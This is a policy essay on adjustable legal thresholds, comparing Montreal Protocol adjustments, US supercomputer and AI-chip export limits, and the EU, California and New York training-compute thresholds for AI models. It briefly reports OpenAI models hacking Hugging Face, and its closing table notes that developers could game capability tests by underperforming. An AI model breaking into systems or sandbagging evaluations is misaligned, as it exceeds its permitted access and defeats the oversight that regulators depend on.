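Countries have even more reason than legislatures to resist rules that others can change, since a treaty normally binds only those that ratify it. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, accepted such rules. The protocol limited the production and use of CFCs, chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under Article 2(9), a meeting of the parties can "adjust" the limits for chemicals already on the treaty's list. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after formal notice of the decision, including parties whose parliaments never vote on it.

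| Decision | What developed countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| Original protocol, 1987 | Halve them by mid-1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | End nearly all production and use by 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | End nearly all production and use by 1996 |

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can't add a new chemical by adjustment. That takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting in June 1990 adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and bound every party, while the amendment didn't take effect until August 1992 and at first bound only a minority of them. The parties adopted adjustments in seven different years between 1990 and 2018. The 2007 adjustment moved up the end of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by ten years.

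The Montreal Protocol requires an expert assessment at least every four years. Separate panels study the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and costs. The technology panel and its committees have included many engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals, who knew which substitutes worked. In the first assessment, in 1989, the experts found that industry could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000, and on that advice governments chose that date in London the next year. The AI Act's Scientific Panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider, so its members are more independent but know less about what companies can do.

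It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that some of them expected to profit from selling the substitutes. Rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of switching, and poorer ones had about ten more years to comply. Parties could also restrict trade with countries that stayed out of the treaty. If the parties can't reach consensus, the treaty allows a vote that requires majorities among both developed and developing countries, but they have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

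A compute threshold lacks one of these advantages, which is agreement on the direction of change. Everyone knew that CFC limits should become stricter, so the parties argued only about how fast. The spokesman quoted by Pinsent Masons said that many models were probably above the AI threshold, which could justify raising it, but also that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, which could justify lowering it.

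The protocol also lets the parties decide which exemptions to allow. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat those decisions as binding American law because it saw serious constitutional problems in delegating lawmaking to an international body. Congress had dealt with the main delegation problem in 1990 by requiring the EPA to speed up its own limits whenever the parties speed up theirs. Companies in the United States are therefore bound by a domestic rule, which they can challenge in court.

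### Is it democratic to let officials move the threshold?

Critics object that choosing a threshold is political, even if it looks technical. Doubling the 10^25 threshold might free a national AI company from duties that cost it millions of euros a year, while people exposed to its mistakes lose some protection. Voters can't remove the officials who make that choice, and the votes of 328 elected representatives weren't enough to stop the act on gas and nuclear power. Governments seem to share some of this concern. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a draft of the 2026 amendment as giving the Commission slightly less flexibility.

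Defenders can reply that the legislature made the main choice when it decided that the most capable models should carry extra duties. If it leaves the threshold alone while technology changes, the law will cover a different set of companies from the one legislators intended, and nobody will have voted for that either. Blocking delegated acts might also lead the Commission to use guidelines instead, which Parliament and the Council can't veto.

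This reply works better for small corrections than for large ones. A legislature could therefore set a range within which the threshold may change. If the AI Act let the Commission choose any threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, for instance, developers would know the limits, and a threshold outside them would need a new law. The range would also go out of date eventually, but more slowly than a single number.

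## What happened when export controls were tied to computer speed?

The United States required an export licence for computers above a certain speed. Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents raised that threshold seven times without needing a new law, to almost a thousand times its starting level. In 2016, officials were still raising the limit that replaced it. This is probably the longest attempt to keep a numerical legal standard in step with computing.

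The government controlled exports of fast computers because they help engineers design nuclear weapons and military aircraft. But universities and businesses bought the same machines, which kept getting faster and cheaper.

### How the speed limit worked

The Commerce Department measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a Government Accountability Office report, explains that a higher figure meant more raw power in principle, but not necessarily better performance in a particular application.

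From 1996 the limit depended on where the buyer was. Close allies could buy computers without a licence, while the government allowed almost no sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Most disputes concerned a group called Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell these countries computers above a certain speed, and until 2000 the limit was lower for military buyers.

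*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits up to 2002. The later figures come from the government's rules.

| Date | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 | Military buyers in Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS (all buyers, before the tiers) | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
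| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 |
| 2011 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2012 | 3 | 3 |
| 2014 | 8 | 8 |
| 2016 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Weighted teraflops are a different measure, so the figures from 2006 onwards can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

The computer speed limit in the export controls rose 974-fold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. From 2006 to 2016 it rose about 17-fold, doubling about every two and a half years.

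Around 2000, the limit rose faster than the speed of individual chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists an Intel chip expected in mid-2000 at 1,750 MTOPS, and a computer with eight of them at 12,251, just under the civilian limit of July 1999. The 2002 limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, each capable of 6,500 MTOPS. In two and a half years, the limit rose 15-fold, while the chips became only 3.7 times as fast. The rest of the increase came from basing the limit on a machine with four times as many chips.

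### Waiting for Congress

In November 1997, after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress made the limits harder to raise. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any department involved objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

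The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. Under the act, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress didn't have to approve the increase, but the wait gave it time to pass a law blocking the change.

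In July 1999 President Clinton notified Congress that the level would rise to 6,500. On 1 February 2000 the administration announced that the wait for that increase was over and that the next level would be 12,500. That level took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the administration announced an increase to 28,000, which could not take effect until February 2001. During these waits, the government was enforcing levels that it already considered too low.

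The act did not delay changes to the licensing limit for civilian buyers. In late 1999 a company could sell a 12,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese university without a licence, but still had to notify the government of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS, a level that single chips from AMD and Motorola already exceeded. In July, Commerce Secretary William Daley had shown reporters a PlayStation due out for the holidays that would need a licence if the limits stayed the same, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999).

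Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 fast computers to Tier 3 countries, and only 141 of those computers required a licence.

The delays had other causes besides the waiting period. The limits had already gone unchanged for almost two years when Congress passed the act. The administration also put off the 1999 increase to avoid partisan attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, and the increase announced in January 2002 took effect that March.

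Computer companies wanted the limit to rise automatically with an index, such as the speed of the fastest American computer. The Defense Department opposed this, and its deputy secretary, John Hamre, told reporters that somebody had to judge what each increase meant for national security. He suggested a review every six months. An index would have been quicker and more predictable, so the case against it depends on how well officials made those judgments.

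### What the auditors found

GAO examined the reasons for each increase from 1996 onwards and repeatedly found them inadequate. The government had relied on a Stanford University study's conclusion that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too widespread to control when it set the 1996 limits. GAO found no empirical evidence behind that conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, anything below 4,000 or 5,000 was already uncontrollable.

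In 1999 GAO could not assess the new speed limits for computers exported to Tier 3 countries because the president's report didn't define its key terms. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report on the August 2000 increase in the limits covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the justification for the January 2001 increase inadequate.

The case for the 2002 increase was especially weak. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies that spring and found that only Unisys was making them (GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the full list). The government had taken the prediction from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and had not formally studied foreign supply.

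The industry had also warned that foreign competitors would take the market if the limit stayed at 85,000. But the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 33 countries with which the United States coordinates its controls, still had a limit of 28,000. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers in this range to China, Russia or India in 2001.

Defense officials told GAO that the new figure was based on the market and the practical limits of control rather than on what the computers could do for a foreign army. This is a reasonable way to set a limit if buyers can easily get the machines elsewhere, because a licence requirement then protects nobody. But it requires knowing what is for sale. In 1999 the limits were low enough to cover a games console, and in 2002 the government removed controls on servers that hardly anyone was selling yet.

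The Defense Department later argued that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and computers changed so fast. It was probably right, but it hadn't asked Congress to change the requirement. The reports therefore contained little of the security analysis that Congress was meant to examine during the waiting period.

### Why the measure stopped working

The limits applied to individual computers, but engineers had learned to link ordinary machines into clusters that worked together on one problem. By 1999 they had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS even after the August 2000 increase. A buyer who could not get a licence for one fast computer could instead buy many slower ones and link them, and GAO found such a cluster at a research centre in India.

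A Defense Department analysis concluded in October 2001 that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance computer. Clusters were also harder to run than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to do much of the job scheduling and data movement by hand. Controls on the most specialised machines could therefore still slow a foreign weapons programme, but a limit in MTOPS didn't separate those machines well from ordinary ones.

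The formula also overstated the performance of ordinary chips because it counted simple operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to do very quickly to process video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department rule that replaced MTOPS, estimated that counting these operations could double a machine's apparent ability to do scientific work.

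Under the new measure, an exporter counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind most useful for scientific simulations. The exporter then multiplies the count per second by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. A machine without vector processors reached the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops at 2.5 trillion operations per second (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), while a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion.

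The government set this limit partly to avoid controlling computing power that China could already assemble in clusters. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed under special conditions since 2002 could now go to Tier 3 countries without a licence. Once again, officials could not document how they had chosen the limit.

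The Stanford researchers called MTOPS a poor measure in 1995, but the government took more than ten years to replace it. Presidents raised the limit five more times between January 1996 and the replacement. Raising a limit is easier than recognising that the metric behind it no longer measures what matters and agreeing on a new one. The 1998 act made the problem worse because it required the president to justify each new level but not to consider whether MTOPS was still the right measure.

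The Commerce Department said in 2002 that it needed a change in the law to replace MTOPS. The government eventually replaced it by regulation, after reporting the new limit to Congress under the 1998 act, even though the act still referred to MTOPS.

Officials could make mistakes even when revising numbers that appeared in many places. While converting the regulations in 2006, they found that a rule about notifying Congress still used 500 MTOPS. They had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure while raising the main limit, although by then computers that slow were no longer subject to national security controls.

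### The same problem with AI chips

The 2006 measure was designed for scientific simulations. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because chips can process shorter numbers faster and training a model tolerates the small errors that result. The measure therefore ignored most of the calculations that made an AI chip useful.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a separate test for chips going to China. It multiplied the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving a score of

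312 × 16 = 4,992.

It also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

The second condition singled out chips suited to large clusters, but it also made the rule easy to avoid. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to keep its chips below one of them. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its more powerful H100.

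The Bureau took almost a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the controls. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, it also controlled chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. A chip with a score of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.4, so it needed a licence.

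The 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China that December. If the limit stays fixed at 4,800, it will cover more ordinary products as they get faster. Officials in the 1990s raised the limit on computers to release goods they thought they couldn't control, but the limit on AI chips has a different purpose, and keeping it fixed can put China further behind as the best chips improve.

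The 2023 rule's lower band for data-centre chips started at a score of 2,400 for many designs. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It calculated much more slowly than the H100 but could read data from its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. The score didn't measure memory speed, which matters when a trained model generates text because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

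In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or data-exchange speeds. The requirement applied at once, and Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it had made or ordered for China. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. Export rules can change this quickly because American agencies don't have to invite public comment before regulating military or foreign affairs.

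In January 2026 the Bureau agreed to consider applications for more powerful chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip going to China qualified if its score was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second, subject to conditions on testing and the number sold. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, met both limits. Its score was almost seven times that of the H20, which had needed a licence nine months earlier.

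Unlike the 2023 rule, the 2026 rule sets limits on memory as well as calculation. A chip must stay below both limits to qualify for easier treatment, so a manufacturer can't qualify by reducing just one figure, as Nvidia did with the A800.

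## Has the training-compute threshold kept up with AI?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has stayed the same since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. At the time, it covered only a handful of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. By mid-2025 it covered about 33, many of them no longer near the frontier. California and New York chose 10^26, and by the end of 2026 that threshold missed some models that had advanced the frontier. Whether either number is too high or too low depends on what the law is meant to cover.

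### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers like training compute partly because a developer can estimate it in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several other reasons. Models trained with more compute generally perform better. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Compute is expensive, so a threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply.

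Besides the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens, there is a method that starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. If it gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips together do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days.

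The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues advise the regulator to ask for both estimates, since a large gap between them could mean that a developer has left something out. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would also deserve a closer look.

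The link between training compute and ability has weakened, however. Some models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and this computation isn't part of training. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and it is debatable whether the computation that produced the text should count as training compute. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with a few exceptions. They warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design their training around it.

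Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, had already argued for a limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which treats the threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it should notify the regulator and test the model, and the results should help determine which safeguards the model needs. The AI Act largely follows this approach, but its duties to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft apply whatever the tests find.

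### What happens when a model crosses 10^25

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because nobody commits that much money without a plan. The Commission can therefore hear about a model months before anyone can use it. An early notification can include little about the risks because the model can't do anything yet, so Erben and colleagues suggest further reports after training and when the model is final.

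Once the presumption applies, the provider has the duties for models with systemic risk. When it notifies the Commission, it can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally doesn't pose systemic risks. For example, a company that used its compute inefficiently could present test results showing that its model is much weaker than the leading ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

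The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A much stronger generation of models from other companies might qualify as such a reason, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

The threshold determines who has to make the case. A provider whose model is just above it has to prove that the model is an exception, whereas the Commission has to justify designating a model just below it.

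### Two aims that need different numbers

A compute threshold can pick out the few most advanced models at any given time, or cover every model that reaches a certain level of ability. In December 2023, the 10^25 threshold did both reasonably well, because only the most advanced models had reached the level of GPT-4.

If a law is meant to cover only the leaders, its threshold has to rise as training runs grow. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At fourfold annual growth, a threshold starting at 10^25 has to reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years.

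A law that is meant to cover a fixed level of ability has to lower its threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to measure such changes. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so they combined many tests into one scale of ability on which old and new models can be compared. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An ability that took 10^25 operations would then take, two years later,

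10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23.

| Years after the threshold is set | To keep covering only the leaders | To keep covering the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of 576, and each further year multiplies the gap by 24. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, but the aims would still conflict at a slower rate of improvement. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same ability would take 1.1 × 10^24 operations after two years, about a ninth of the original amount.

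Lowering the threshold that far would also bring in old models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, so it would exceed a threshold of 2.8 × 10^23 despite being far weaker than GPT-4. Training compute doesn't measure how well the developer used it. A law that lowered its threshold as training became more efficient would therefore probably need a second condition, such as a cut-off date, to exclude older models. Erben and colleagues raise this possibility and regard a lower threshold as a last resort.

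The same ability can also become less dangerous over time. If software companies use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their programs, a model that could once have broken into them poses less of a threat. A regulator worried about harm might therefore let the threshold for a given ability rise, or at least fall more slowly than efficiency improves.

The AI Act's wording doesn't settle which aim should prevail. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favors covering only those. But the Act also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold, and they usually justify lowering it. Its other example, more efficient hardware, makes large training runs cheaper and is a reason to raise the threshold.

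Even a law aimed only at the leading models has to account for training efficiency, because the most capable model doesn't always take the most compute to train. If one company trains a leading model with a fifth of its rivals' compute, a threshold that rises with the largest training runs will miss that model.

### How many models exceed the thresholds?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found only two models from 2020 that were trained with more than 10^23 operations, but more than 40 from 2023. It lists 33 models at or above 10^25, plus another 22 that it considers probably below the threshold but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

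Many entries are estimates, because companies seldom publish their training compute. When a language model's details are secret, Epoch AI often infers the compute from test scores. In a check against models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 for its first Mistral Large model, which is too close to the threshold for outsiders to tell which side the model is on, though Mistral would know.

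*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval), with a median of 165. The forecast is based on models released between 2017 and 2023.

Kumar and Manning first projected how much compute the world will use for AI. They averaged two estimates of annual growth, 3.4-fold from an earlier analysis and 6.3-fold from historical data, giving the lower one three times as much weight. The result was about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Companies would use the rest for things such as running models for customers and carrying out experiments.

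Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. That share came to 1.22 × 10^26 operations, enough for about six models of 2 × 10^25 each. Kumar and Manning assumed later years would follow a similar pattern, and their program drew models of random sizes until the compute for each size range ran out. The forecast is so wide partly because it depends heavily on the largest model's share of the year's training compute, which they let vary between 5% and 50%.

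Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes its estimate by starting from investment in the largest training run and working down to smaller runs. It counts each new training run once, no matter how many versions of the model the company later releases.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning | about 30 | 2 |
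| Start of 2027, forecast by Epoch AI | | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, forecast by Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030, forecast by Epoch AI | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges in the Epoch AI rows come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario, not a confidence interval. All these forecasts use data on notable models, such as those with many users or record test results, so they may leave out less prominent ones.

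The AI Act could cover fewer models than Kumar and Manning counted, because some companies won't offer theirs in the EU and some video generators may not qualify as general-purpose models. It could also cover more if companies that modify other developers' models take on duties of their own. The count leaves out both effects.

With 165 models to supervise, the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would have more than four each. The Code's lighter rules for models that resemble earlier ones would reduce that work somewhat, and most of the models will come from a few companies. Even so, if the threshold stays at 10^25, the Office will have to either spend part of its time on models several years behind the frontier or decide informally which ones to ignore.

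### Capable models below 10^26

If Kumar and Manning are right, raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models it covers by the end of 2028. But going by Kaplan's disclosure, it would also exclude most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

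The company didn't say which models exceed 10^26. In the discussion that backslashN started, another contributor guessed that the Mythos and Fable models do, that Opus 5.5 probably does, and that several earlier Opus models don't.

One company's figures can't refute a forecast about the whole industry. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may have used more than 10^26 operations for models of similar ability. The figures are also self-reported. But they are direct evidence about models whose compute outsiders could previously only estimate. They show that a frontier developer can stay below a threshold that lawmakers chose with frontier developers in mind.

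McCandlish said the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside the rules because they relied on a 10^26 threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026, it has advised lawmakers to use 10^25 for models from large developers.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it would cover more Claude models. This makes the proposal more credible, since a developer that asks for stricter rules may hope to burden its rivals, especially if it already does most of what the rules require. McCandlish's expectation also implies that a good number of Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold would cover those models, so on this evidence it has remained more useful than California's for identifying frontier models, though it also covers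 many others.

Efficient training causes a similar problem for international agreements. Some proposals would have governments monitor only the largest clusters of chips, on the assumption that dangerous models need them. backslashN pointed out that this assumption becomes unsafe if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough to train such models.

### What the Commission's study recommended

In an October 2025 study, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They considered compute most useful for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because using it to track a fixed level of ability gets harder as efficiency improves. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

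Kumar and Manning considered three ways to keep the threshold up to date. One is for a law to tie it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. They found that such a threshold would cover a fairly stable number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year up to 2028. It would also adjust without any decision by officials.

But a developer would then need to know its rivals' compute to tell whether the law applied to its own model. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, which is 5 × 10^26, and a company plans a model of 8 × 10^25. The law covers that model until a rival announces a run of 10^27, which raises the threshold to 10^26. A company could also exempt its smaller models by announcing one enormous run, or by exaggerating its size. The rule would be unreliable, too, while most companies keep their figures secret.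 If officials used outside estimates, and the company with the largest run was more efficient than they realised, they would overestimate its compute and set the threshold too high.

Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. Officials would examine how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency, as well as the size of the largest training run. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for it to roughly double before the next one. But companies might time their projects around the reviews, and a sudden technical advance could come just after one.

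The third possibility is continuous assessment by an expert body, which could respond at any time and would build up knowledge that occasional committees lack. Erben and colleagues leaned towards this, but acknowledged that it would be less predictable for developers. Training a large model usually takes two to six months, and a change to the threshold partway through could alter the developer's duties. To give some warning, the regulator could publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. The forecast wouldn't bind the regulator, but a developer could use it when planning a model.

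Twice-yearly reviews fit poorly with the EU's procedure. A delegated act on the threshold would normally take about seven and a half months, so officials would finish the next review before the change from the previous one took effect. They would have to either skip every second review or base the threshold on predictions. A yearly change with a published forecast would therefore fit the procedure better, unless the legislature gives the Commission a faster route.

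The advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure, because better methods seem to have mattered more in its case than larger training runs. Erben and colleagues based the advice on the view that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency, which they called highly uncertain. They warned that if efficiency began growing faster, the threshold might have to be lowered instead, and said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. The Commission could raise the threshold and then designate the efficient models one by one, but it would first have to find them, which the threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

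### How the Commission has handled the threshold

The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter asked for a revision in July 2025. That month Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to use the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September to brief national governments, which are represented on the board, about updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the Code's chairs, also supported a revision, together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Act already allows this, but only in exceptional cases, so he presumably wanted something easier to use.

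The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. It had a good reason, since it could change the number by delegated act without reopening the Act. But this left the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus, whose deadline forced the institutions to agree.

In February 2026 a review of the threshold was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described by LexisNexis. The Commission gave lower priority to revising the criteria for designating individual models, which was odd because designation is how it can deal with powerful models that a compute threshold misses.

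By April, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. The 2023 threshold was still in place when the Commission gained the power to fine companies on 2 August, and by early December there was no clear public sign that it had proposed a new one.

The delay may have prevented a mistake. If the Commission had started a delegated act when the study appeared in October 2025 and followed its advice, a threshold of 10^26 could have taken effect around the end of May 2026. The AI Office would then have begun enforcement without automatic authority over most of that year's Claude models. But the Commission didn't know this at the time and hasn't publicly cited it as a reason for waiting. The delay kept the threshold stable for developers, but they had no assurance that it would stay the same for the next model they were planning.

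Disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold also makes it easier to do nothing. France and Germany ask for a higher threshold in Europe, while Anthropic asks American lawmakers for a lower one. Both sides could defeat their own purposes if they treat compute as a fixed measure of ability. Raising the EU threshold reduces paperwork for companies with mediocre models, but it also exempts the most efficient frontier developers. The EU could instead make it easier for companies to rebut the presumption that a model trained with a great deal of compute is highly capable. That would help companies with mediocre models and keep the efficient developers covered.

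### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

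The revenue test spares start-ups the heavier duties, and a company can tell from its accounts at the start of each year whether it meets the test. But the test doesn't correct an outdated compute threshold, because the heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. A company with $50 billion in revenue and excellent models would have no duties as a frontier developer if it trained each model with 9 × 10^25 operations.

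California's law covers a company once any of its models exceeds the threshold. If any Claude model exceeds 10^26 operations, for example, Anthropic needs a risk plan. But it doesn't have to publish the required information for a new model below the threshold, even if that model is more capable than an older one above it. Unlike the Commission, California's officials can't designate such a model individually, and a developer above the threshold can't rebut its status.

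The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, a threshold that would have become harder to reach as training became cheaper. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

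Matching definitions let developers work out once whether they are covered in both states. They also make the compute threshold harder to change, because the definitions would no longer match if only one state changed it.

California at least requires its Department of Technology to send the legislature any recommended updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, how simple that would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three, so the department may be reluctant to replace it.

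A new California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. If the department recommends a different threshold at the start of 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change will usually apply from January 2028. By then, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the recommendation will take about 1.7 × 10^25, if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

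## What else could AI obligations be tied to?

California's Department of Technology could recommend replacing training compute with another measure instead of changing the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to state a policy's goal clearly and choose the threshold to fit it. A measure that works well for deciding who must report accidents may not suit deciding who must test a model for dangerous abilities.

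Any replacement has to do better than compute on at least some of four criteria: whether developers can know in advance that a duty will apply to them, how closely the measure follows risk, how easily developers can manipulate it, and whether it keeps up with technology without a new decision.

| What triggers the duty | Known in advance? | Follows risk? | Open to manipulation? | Moves by itself? |
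|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best current model | Only in part, because it depends on rivals | In part | Through the choice of what to release | Yes |
| Test results | Only after training | Closely, if the tests are good | Yes, by underperforming | No, and tests wear out |
| Size of the developer | Yes | Indirectly | By restructuring the company | No |
| Number of users | In part | For harms that come from mass use | Through the way users are counted | No |
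| Pretraining loss | Mostly | Misses later training | Yes, cheaply | No |
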